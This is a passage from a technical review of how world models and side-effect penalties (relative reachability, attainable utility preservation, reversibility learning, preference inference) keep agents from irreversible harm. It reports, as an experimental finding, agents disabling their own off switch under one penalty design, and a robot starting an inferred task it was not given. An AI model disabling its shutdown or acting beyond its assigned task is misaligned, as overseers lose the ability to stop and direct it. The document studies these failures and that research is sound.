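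The difference was clearer for a simulated two-legged walker. A planner using the true simulator moved it forward 14.43 metres on average, compared with 9.15 metres using a model trained with the remedy, and 0.06 and 0.66 metres using the two standard models. The remedy cannot recover information that a frozen encoder has already discarded, which matters for systems built on ready-made vision models. When the researchers froze the image encoder and trained only the layers after it, the remedy allowed the simple controller to balance the pole with one encoder, iBOT, but not with another, DINOv2.

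### When prediction does recover the state

LeCun also co-wrote a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that in a certain kind of world, a JEPA that fully satisfies the same two training aims must recover the whole state, apart from a rotation or reflection of its coordinates.

The two theorems are compatible because they describe different worlds. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) sets out the conditions of the positive result. The world's hidden factors follow independent bell curves, and each changes according to

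$$s' = r s + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < r < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise. Every deviation shrinks on average, so there are no unstable directions to lose. The latent state also has exactly as many numbers as the world has factors, which leaves no room for dropping one. In the example with the stack, the tilt grew, and the latent state had one number for a world with two. It is still open whether the guarantee holds even approximately when the latent state has many more numbers than the world has factors, according to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026). Without some added structure, recovering the true state is generally impossible, as *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes.

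The positive result extends to planning, but only for cost functions that don't change when the latent coordinates are rotated. A cost function that penalizes breaking a vase does change, because it depends on one particular fact about the world. Someone would still have to find where the latent state encodes that fact.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) shows that an encoder that sees a single image without motion blur must give the same latent state to two situations with the same positions and opposite velocities, however it is trained. For example, a vase rocking towards the edge of a shelf and one rocking back from it look identical as they pass through the same position. The model's best prediction is then the average of the two futures. Toso and colleagues avoid this by giving the encoder two consecutive images.

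### Situations that share a latent state

The distinction that Wang and colleagues draw between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency can be made exact. Let $\phi(x)$ be the latent state of situation $x$, and $r(x,a)$ and $c(x,a)$ the reward and the damage that plan $a$ would bring there. The latent state is enough for the task if

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,a) = r(x',a) \quad \text{for every } a,$$

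and enough for safety if the same holds with $c$ in place of $r$. A latent state that omits the vase passes the first test for a robot with orders to fetch the book, but fails the second. Some world models come close to building in this gap. MuZero, a planning system from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, without reconstructing what it observes.

Wang and colleagues suggest judging a model's errors by whether they change a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks as safest. By that standard, a tiny error about the tilt could be more serious than a large error about the colour of the wall.

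The merging of situations limits safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it if it would lead to failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* states that if a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, any filter that uses only that state and the proposed action will treat the action the same way in both. A better classifier cannot fix this, and a second encoder can help only if the image contains the missing information.

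In practice no two recorded latent states are exactly equal, so the study groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions that fall in a cell which also contains a hazard, meaning an action that led to failure. Suppose that the recordings fill three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

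Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 10) / 100 = 40%. A filter that treats every action in a cell the same way can catch all ten hazards only by refusing everything in B and C, including 40 safe actions. The study proves that the overlap is always the minimum loss of safe actions for a filter of this kind that catches every recorded hazard. A filter that refused only cell C would reject 10 safe actions instead of 40, but it would let through two of the ten hazards.

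The researchers measured the overlap in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block towards a goal. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. They compared three latent states. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

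| Latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs the filter told apart | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without failure labels | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained to predict the labels | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of the goals without any filter, but the ball hit a wall or the block in nearly half of all episodes, compared with about 7% with the filter on the separate encoder.

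The researchers had trained the world model to recover actions, the remedy from Toso and colleagues, but its latent state still left out the block. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only what the actions can change, because the ball could not move the block. A vase that the robot never touched in training could disappear from the latent state for the same reason. An average can hide such a gap. The world model's filter let through only 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused.

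These numbers come from one maze and one world model, and the overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent states. When they used twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the world model and 37% for the separate encoder, so the ranking stayed the same. The encoder that kept the block was trained only on failure labels. In this case, the image contained the information that safety required, but learning to predict did not preserve it.

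*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows when a safety margin can make up for information an encoder drops. Suppose a shelf is safe as long as $1 - p - 2\theta \ge 0$, where $p is its position and $\theta$ is its tilt, but the filter receives only the position and computes $1 - p$. If the hidden tilt shrinks over time and never exceeds 0.1, the filter overstates safety by at most 0.2, so requiring $1 - p \ge 0.2$ is enough. If the tilt keeps growing and the harm grows with it, no fixed margin is enough, and no monitor limited to latent states and actions can detect the failure. If the harm levels off, as it does once a vase is in pieces, some fixed margin is enough, but it may be so large that the filter blocks nearly every action.

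In general, they prove that the true safety score $h$ satisfies

$$h(x_t) \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right),$$

provided that the filter starts within its limits and does not overrate a chosen reference situation for each latent state. Here $\gamma$ is the model's prediction error, $L$ and $\alpha$ are constants of the filter, and $\bar D$ is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference among situations with the same latent state. Perfect prediction makes $\gamma$ zero and leaves $\bar D$ untouched. When Mootz and colleagues tried this on learned encoders for the cart and pole, the prediction error did not show which encoders had a useful guarantee, but the second term did.

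### What capable agents must have learned

It is also possible to start from what an agent can do and ask what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered any agent that takes a goal and chooses actions. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, an observer can reconstruct the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

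$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof resembles a series of bets. Suppose that pulling out a book knocks over a plastic cup with some probability. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then pull out the book 100 times with at most 20 falls, or raise its right arm and then pull out the book 100 times with more than 20 falls. A capable agent chooses the way that is more likely to succeed, so the arm it raises shows whether it treats falls as rarer or more common than about one in five. By varying the number 20, the observer can find the probability quite precisely from the agent's behaviour, even if no component of the agent looks like a world model.

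This argument requires the agent to return to the starting state after each pull, with the cup upright again. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that every state is reachable from every other. The assumption holds for a plastic cup but not for an heirloom vase, which can't be used for 100 pulls if it shatters on the first. The theorem thus excludes strictly irreversible changes, but it allows changes that take a lot of time or resources to reverse, because the goals limit neither. Agents might still learn about irreversible changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

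The bound is also weak for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for an outcome that happens half the time, and about 1.5 points for a fall that happens once in 100 pulls. The second figure is larger than the probability of the fall itself, so the bound is compatible with an agent whose choices treat the fall as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not have learned low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about transition probabilities.

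The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with $\delta$ below one half, but keeps the reachability assumption. The extension also requires goals to be stated in terms of the true state. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot judged by whether its camera shows a tidy shelf would not need to know whether anything behind the shelf is broken.

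This theorem is consistent with the results on JEPAs because its agents have to succeed at goals involving every part of their world, including the cup. A robot that only ever fetches books could do its job well without a model of anything else. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the agent using a world model to plan, so it cannot establish model-based foresight.

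### Two owners and one vase

Suppose a robot has a perfect model of a room, with nothing missing from its latent state. It works in two homes with identical shelves. One owner treasures the vase, and the other wants it smashed. A sideways pull always breaks it in both homes. If breaking the vase is worth −20 to the first owner and 5 to the second, and the time lost by lifting it off first is worth −1 to either, the robot should lift it off in the first home and pull in the second.

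The physics is the same in both homes, so the world model is too. Any rule that chooses actions from the model alone must do the same thing in both homes, so it will be wrong in one. Richens and colleagues describe planning as taking two inputs, a world model and a goal. They also point out that an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions and a world model, but the model alone is not enough for this inference either.

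A robot with a perfect model could still discover that the damage is permanent by searching for actions that lead back to the intact vase and finding none, but it could not learn from the model that the damage is unwanted.

A complete world model would presumably include the owners. It could predict that one will cry over the pieces and the other will cheer, so its predictions for the two homes would differ. Models trained on large amounts of human behaviour or writing probably contain a lot of this kind of information about what people value. But a planner whose scoring ignores the owner would still choose the sideways pull, even if its rollout showed the owner crying. Prediction can therefore supply knowledge of what people want, if the model covers people, but giving that knowledge weight in the robot's choices takes something else, such as a cost signal or an objective that refers to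 people's wishes.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a partial answer for when nobody knows which owner the robot is dealing with. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as developing a natural area. They showed that when better information may arrive later, delaying the irreversible step has extra value because the decision maker can still respond to what they learn. This option value doesn't depend on risk aversion.

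Suppose the robot assigns a probability of only 10% to the owner treasuring the vase. It can break the vase now, move it and never break it, or move it, ask the owner, and break it only if the owner wants that.

| Plan | Owner treasures it (10%) | Owner wants it smashed (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it now | −20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Move it and never break it | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Move it, ask, then decide | −1 | 4 | 3.5 |

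Asking is the best choice even though the owner probably doesn't want the vase. If the robot can ask, moving the vase is better whenever the chance that the owner treasures it is above 5%, but if the robot will never find out, the threshold is 24%.

The argument is that physical irreversibility can help a robot protect values it doesn't know. An intact vase can be broken later, but a broken one can't be made intact again, so a robot with a good world model could predict which action rules out a later choice. General rules against losing options rest on a related idea.

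However, a robot that is sure that only the book matters gains nothing from waiting, no matter how well it predicts. For the robot to be uncertain, someone has to give it a range of things that people might care about and a rough idea of how much. If the range leaves out vases, or puts the greatest possible loss at 0.5 instead of 20, the robot in the example should break the vase, because moving it means a loss of 1. This information has to come from somewhere other than the model of the room.

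The goal of keeping options open also doesn't determine when the robot should use one. Making an omelette is irreversible, and a whole egg can still be made into one later, so a robot that cared only about preserving options would never cook. It would cook only if it valued breakfast more than keeping the egg, and that comparison requires the preferences that were missing.

In some situations, every choice is irreversible. If the vase is already falling towards a laptop, the robot may be able to save only one of them, and either loss would be permanent. Waiting for better information would also be irreversible, because the vase would keep falling.

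## Simulated-world experiments with rules against irreversible change

A designer who can't list everything fragile in a room can still give an agent one general rule, such as a penalty for making situations unreachable. Researchers have tested these rules mostly in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square and learns by trial and error. The rules prevent much of the damage that an agent given only its task would cause. They can also make the agent behave strangely, such as by taking a customer's food away or breaking a vase it has just rescued.

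### Counting the states that are lost

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained agents on the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a comparison state known as the baseline, $d$ measures how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

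One candidate for $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This works badly when the task itself requires something irreversible. After one cracked egg the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases adds nothing to it. Relative reachability instead measures how much access to other states the agent has lost:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

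Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can reach $y$ from $x$ with certainty and 0 if it never can. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room has ten possible states, five with a vase intact and five with it broken. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all ten. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five intact states, so the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5, which is multiplied by a weight $\beta$. If walking round the vase reduces task reward by 0.2 and the penalty applies once, the agent walks round it when $0.5\beta > 0.2$, or $\beta > 0.4$. Now suppose that cracking an egg makes just as many states unreachable, but making an omelette adds 1 to task reward. The agent cooks as long as $\beta < 2$. With $\beta$ between 0.4 and 2, it avoids breaking the vase and still makes the omelette, without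 being told anything about vases or eggs.

The rule gets this right only because the task reward for the omelette is large. It counts every state equally, so it would penalize breaking an heirloom and breaking a jam jar equally if both made the same number of states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but this would reintroduce some of the information about people's values that the rule was meant to do without.

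Their box experiment shows the advantage of counting how many states become unreachable. An agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route left the box in a corner, where the agent could never retrieve it. A slightly longer route left the box movable, but both routes made the exact starting arrangement unreachable. Agents without a penalty pushed the box into the corner, and so did agents penalized for making the baseline state unreachable. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route almost every time.

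However, the researchers chose the weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each test, picking whichever of eight values did best on a hidden score that did count the corner as bad. The agent never received that score, but the designers' knowledge of the right behaviour still influenced the result through the choice of $\beta$.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works while nothing else in the world changes. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it makes some states that were reachable at the start unreachable. Agents with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. Agents with relative reachability and this baseline took it off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it. The researchers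 call this fault interference.

In their study of Alice and the vase, Shah and colleagues penalised an agent for any change from the initial features of a room where a toy train was running. The agent immediately broke the train, which stopped it from changing position.

An inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. But in a further test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a fault known as offsetting. Only versions that placed no penalty on the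 rescue itself reliably avoided offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended a stepwise baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the next comparison already includes the intact vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. With this baseline, relative reachability did well on the sushi, vase and box tests.

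The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, and by then the baseline includes the breakage. To catch it, the penalty has to compare two rollouts at the moment of the action, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state that would have followed if the agent had stayed idle. The agent does nothing further in either rollout, and the vase breaks only in the first. So even a rule that doesn't specify which outcomes are harmful may need a world model that predicts well.

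An agent can correctly predict a side effect and still have no incentive to prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that opens a door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes a broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper recommends a baseline of inaction from the very start, in which the vase stays intact, because it gives the agent a reason to close the door.

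Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. People would want the agent to close the door but not to return the vase, and comparing states can't distinguish the two cases without some information about what the task was for.

Doing nothing can also be hard to define, or dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if side effects were measured against that crash, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* mentions a worse possibility, that the agent might judge taking its hands off the wheel to be the least disruptive action. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to specify the default for each kind of task.

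A designer must also decide whether to penalize gains in options as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when a relative reachability penalty counted only losses, presumably because an agent that keeps running has more options than one that stops. Counting gains as well prevented this, but it also discourages useful changes that create new options.

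### Keeping arbitrary goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of goals. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward as

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|,$$

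where $r$ is the task reward, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If the agent could score 0.8 on an auxiliary goal after waiting, but only 0.3 after pulling the book, then pulling the book costs it $0.5\lambda$. The goals need not describe what people want. The idea, close to that of option value, is that an agent which keeps many goals attainable will probably keep people's real goals attainable too.

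Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, which follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life and has far more states than earlier test worlds. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. A small disturbance can therefore destroy a pattern or spread across the board. Agents earn points by building or removing certain patterns, but green patterns earn them none. Many green patterns are fragile, and an agent can disturb moving ones just by walking past, because cells next to it stop changing. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with what they would have become without the agent.

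The researchers used a single auxiliary goal with no intended meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations, then trained on its task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

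| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty, for any change from the starting board, reduced side effects more when the agent was removing patterns or building among many green cells. It had an advantage in those levels because almost nothing changed unless the agent changed it. But the agent earned less task reward, since the penalty for moving a crate out of the way and back was as large as the penalty for lasting damage. In the levels with random growth, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

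It is unclear why one arbitrary number protects green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes almost any goal harder to attain, so a single goal is enough to detect the damage. If so, more goals should work at least as well, as they did in earlier, smaller worlds. In SafeLife, four or eight goals did worse than one, which surprised the researchers, and they don't claim to know why. They also tried replacing the encoder with a random weighted sum of the image, which barely reduced side effects on most tasks but cut them by 48% on the levels with random growth.

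The researchers tuned their settings on the easier building task and kept them for the others, so the method didn't need retuning for each world. However, the main results come from the same eight levels on which each agent had trained, which makes them less convincing. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent even when every episode took place on a new level. With a large $\lambda$, the agent stopped moving altogether.

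The trained agent relies on having learned to avoid a penalty, although the penalty came from a formula rather than a list of harms. It also disturbed many patterns while learning. SafeLife has navigation levels that would test foresight more directly, but Turner and colleagues left these to later work. In these levels, the agent has to cross either patterns that grow back or oscillating patterns that don't, and the immediate disturbance looks much the same either way.

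### Rewarding what the agent could do next

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives a similar rule from a simple assumption, that after the current task somebody will want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward for being in a good position to do it:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach $i$ from $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal three steps away contributes $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ before weighting.

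On its own, this reward again leads the agent to take the sushi, because a later task might need it. To prevent this, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* adds an imaginary second agent that stood idle during the current task and then sets off for the same goal. The term for each goal becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the idle agent finds itself. If the customer has eaten the sushi by then, the idle agent can never reach a goal that needs it, so $N_i(s')$ is infinite and the term is zero whatever the real agent does. Taking the dish no longer brings any benefit. In worlds without chance, the rule produces the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start.

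The experiments compared it with the common approach of rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state. They also included a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes against walls, where the boxes stay stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck, of 2 | Boxes stuck, of 3 |
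|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Can return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with idle agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with idle agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding an agent for still being able to return to its starting state prevents damage only when the task requires no irreversible step. In the coin puzzles, collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost that reward however it moved the boxes and had no reason to avoid getting them stuck. The future-tasks rule left no boxes stuck when calculated exactly, but with three boxes the exact calculation needed too much memory. The neural network used instead left about a third of the boxes stuck.

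These results depend less on hidden knowledge than the earlier relative reachability results. The researchers set $\beta$ to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task, which requires no score for side effects. They did have to choose the distribution of future tasks, and treated every goal state as equally likely.

### Learning which changes can be undone

The rules so far depend on some estimate of what an agent can still reach. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, judging whether an action is reversible requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, and agents in the standard set-up don't have it. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a substitute in the order of events:

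1. Take two observations that lie fairly close together in one recording, and shuffle them.
2. Train a network to tell which came first.
3. Treat a change as irreversible if the network is nearly certain of the order.

In recordings of the shelf, an intact vase would always come before a broken one, so the network would soon predict that order with high confidence, without anyone having to label the broken vase a failure. A book that people take down and put back would appear on the shelf both before and after it appears off it, so the network would predict the order correctly only about half the time.

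The theory behind this is sound but gives a weak guarantee. Let $\bar\phi$ be the estimated chance that the old state comes after the new one, among recordings that contain both, and let $\phi$ be the chance that the agent ever returns to the old state. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that $\bar\phi \ge \phi/2$. A very low $\bar\phi$ therefore shows that the agent rarely goes back, given how it currently behaves. Showing that it *could not* go back is harder. If every action has a probability of at least $\rho$ in every situation, then a change that the agent can undo within $K$ steps must satisfy

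$$\bar\phi \ge \frac{\rho^K}{2}.$$

For example, an agent with four possible actions that moves at random a tenth of the time has $\rho = 0.1/4 = 0.025$. For a change that takes three steps to undo, the bound is $0.025^3/2$, or about 0.000008. A network's estimate of the chance would have to be below eight in a million to prove that three steps were not enough, and trained networks are unlikely to be that accurate.

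In practice, the network may classify a sequence of events as irreversible only because the agent habitually follows it. If a robot always dusts the shelf before fetching the book, the order is perfectly predictable, even though the robot could do the two tasks in the opposite order. To limit this, the researchers rely on the agent's behaviour changing during training and staying somewhat random. Predictable changes unrelated to the agent, such as a shadow moving across the floor, could presumably cause the same error.

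Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. One version penalizes changes that seem irreversible, but the agent can still make them if the reward is large enough. The other, a safety filter, rejects any proposed action that seems too hard to undo and draws another, so it would never let a robot crack an egg. The researchers report that in small synthetic tasks, agents learned policies that never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task reward. The estimate also made exploration more efficient in Sokoban.

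The network can learn from recordings before the agent starts acting, so the agent itself may not have to break anything. The recordings still have to include things being broken, and the network learns only which changes are permanent, not whether people mind them.

A few answers from people can make such estimates much more reliable. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used the fact that once an agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. A person therefore needs to find only the first such state in a recording. The person says whether the agent could still recover at the midpoint, and each answer halves the part left to search, so a recording of 1,000 steps takes about ten answers instead of 1,000. A classifier learns from these labels. The agent gets a penalty for entering states that the person or the classifier marks as irreversible,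 and it asks for help when it seems to be in one.

In a simulated maze with trenches, the method needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. For a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, it needed about 8,750 labels, while a comparison method used 3 million. The agent asked for about 80 resets while training to move a mug around a table and about 124 while training to insert a peg. Xie and colleagues also tested the unlabelled method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, with an added rule for requesting help, and it needed many more resets, so a small number of failure labels helped considerably.

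"Irreversible" has a narrower meaning in that study. A mug dropped outside the marked area of the table counts as irreversible because the robot can't recover it without help, even though the mug is intact and a person can put it back. Losing the mug also stops the robot from finishing its task, so most of these states are obstacles to the task rather than side effects that don't matter to it. The method also assumes that the best way of doing a task never passes through an irreversible state, which excludes tasks such as making an omelette, where eggs have to be broken. The classifier can also make mistakes that don't show up in the results. In the maze, it marked reachable areas away from the route as irreversible, which happened to help the agent by keeping it on course.

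*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) goes further by letting the agent take back a bad move. The agent keeps a running estimate of how often it gets back to a state within a few steps of taking each action there, and it is penalized for actions with a low estimate. When the result of a move looks much worse than expected, the agent returns to its previous state. The tests used two small, standard problems. In one, the agent walks along a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls. In the other, it drives a taxi and loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place.

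| Unwanted events per episode | Falls from the cliff | Illegal taxi actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | 111.8 |
| Undo only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Penalty and undo together | 0.004 | 0.07 |

The undo accounts for the entire improvement, and the reversibility penalty alone slightly worsened results. The taxi agent with both parts undid about 111 moves per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took. It seems to have kept attempting illegal actions and relied on the undo to cancel them. Sorstkins and colleagues also built the harm into the task reward, which gave the agent an explicit signal for when to go back.

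A robot can't restore a shattered vase, so outside a simulator an agent can rely on an undo only where somebody has kept a way to return to the earlier state, such as a backup of a computer's files. A world model is the obvious place for an undo, because an agent can try an action there, discard the result and try another.

### Evidence that people leave behind

All the rules against losing options have trouble with permanent changes that people want. Shah and colleagues approached this from the other direction, by asking what a person must have cared about to leave a room as it is. Their algorithm considers possible preferences $\theta$ and calculates how likely each would make the observed state $s_0$:

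$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then picks the preferences that best explain the room.

An intact vase is better evidence that people are careful in a busy room than in an empty one, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a careless person would break the vase on one in ten walks across the room, and a careful person on one in a hundred. After 20 walks, the vase survives with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ if the person is careless and $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ if the person is careful. An observer who started with even odds and sees the vase intact should now be $0.82/(0.82+0.12) \approx 87\%$ sure the person is careful. If nobody has crossed the room, the odds stay even.

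This also explains why the robot broke the distant vase. It knew where Alice had started, and her route from there would never have taken her near the vase. When Shah and colleagues replaced this knowledge with equal odds for every starting point, some of the possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The inference algorithm's clearest advantage over relative reachability came in a test with a toy train that stops unless someone puts in a fresh battery. Used batteries cannot be reused or replaced. The robot's stated task was only to stand by a door, but Alice also wanted the train to run. Relative reachability treated using a battery as damage, so the agent let the train stop. The inference algorithm started from a room in which one battery was missing and the train was running. It inferred that Alice was happy to use batteries on the train, and the robot delivered the second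 one. It was the only method in the comparison that could infer that a permanent change was wanted.

This kind of inference can lead a robot to act without instruction. In a room with apples in a basket, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and started picking them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. A robot can also infer the wrong preference from the state of a room. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, not because he likes it that way.

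The 2019 algorithm could consider every possible past because its worlds were tiny. Lindner and colleagues replaced this exhaustive search with learned models that run backwards from the observed state to produce a plausible past. A simulator then runs forward from that past, with a person who has the preferences under consideration. If the backward run contains an intact vase and the forward run ends with a broken one, the algorithm raises its estimate of how much the person values intact vases. The approach worked on simulated bodies with continuous movement. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like figure balancing on its front leg, it recovered a way of getting into that position. Those tests contained nothing to break, so they show that the inference can scale to harder physics, but they don't show that it would prevent breakage there.

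### What a learned model would have to supply

The methods differ greatly in what their designers supplied. In the table, "given" means programmers provided the model, and "learned" means the agent or network acquired it from data.

| Method | Safety information | Model of the world | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | General rule | Given for the results of doing nothing; reachability learned | Small gridworlds |
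| Attainable utility preservation | General rule | None; values of goals learned | SafeLife, with billions of states |
| Future tasks | General rule | Results of doing nothing and values of goals learned | Sokoban with three boxes |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | General rule | None; order of events learned | Sokoban |
| Xie and colleagues | Failure labels | None; classifier learned | Simulated robot arms and a running robot |
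| Sorstkins and colleagues | Costs in the task reward | None; undo given | A taxi problem with 500 states |
| Shah and colleagues | Inference from what people left | Given, with hand-written features | Small gridworlds |
| Lindner and colleagues | Inference from what people left | Simulator given; features and backward model learned | Simulated moving bodies |

None of these agents chose its actions by running a learned world model forward. Such a model could provide the rollouts that the stepwise baseline needs and estimate which states remain reachable, but the rule would then miss changes that the model doesn't represent. In the room with ten states, an encoder that omits the vase merges each intact state with its broken counterpart, which leaves five latent states. The agent can reach all five whether or not the vase is broken, so the penalty for breaking it drops from 0.5 to zero, and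 the agent takes the short route through the vase at any value of $\beta$.

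## Experiments comparing learned penalties with planning in a learned model

Several research groups have built agents that plan with a learned world model, or that train on its rollouts, and compared them with agents that learn only from real penalties. The agents with world models tend to cause fewer accidents while they learn. However, nearly all of them also receive a cost signal, and when researchers leave that signal out, a good world model does little to prevent damage.

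### Learning from a cost limit

Most of these comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, push a box or press buttons. Its designers decided what counts as harm, such as touching or moving a vase in the goal tasks.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, give the usual way of handling a limit $b$ on the average cost per episode, which is to turn it into a price:

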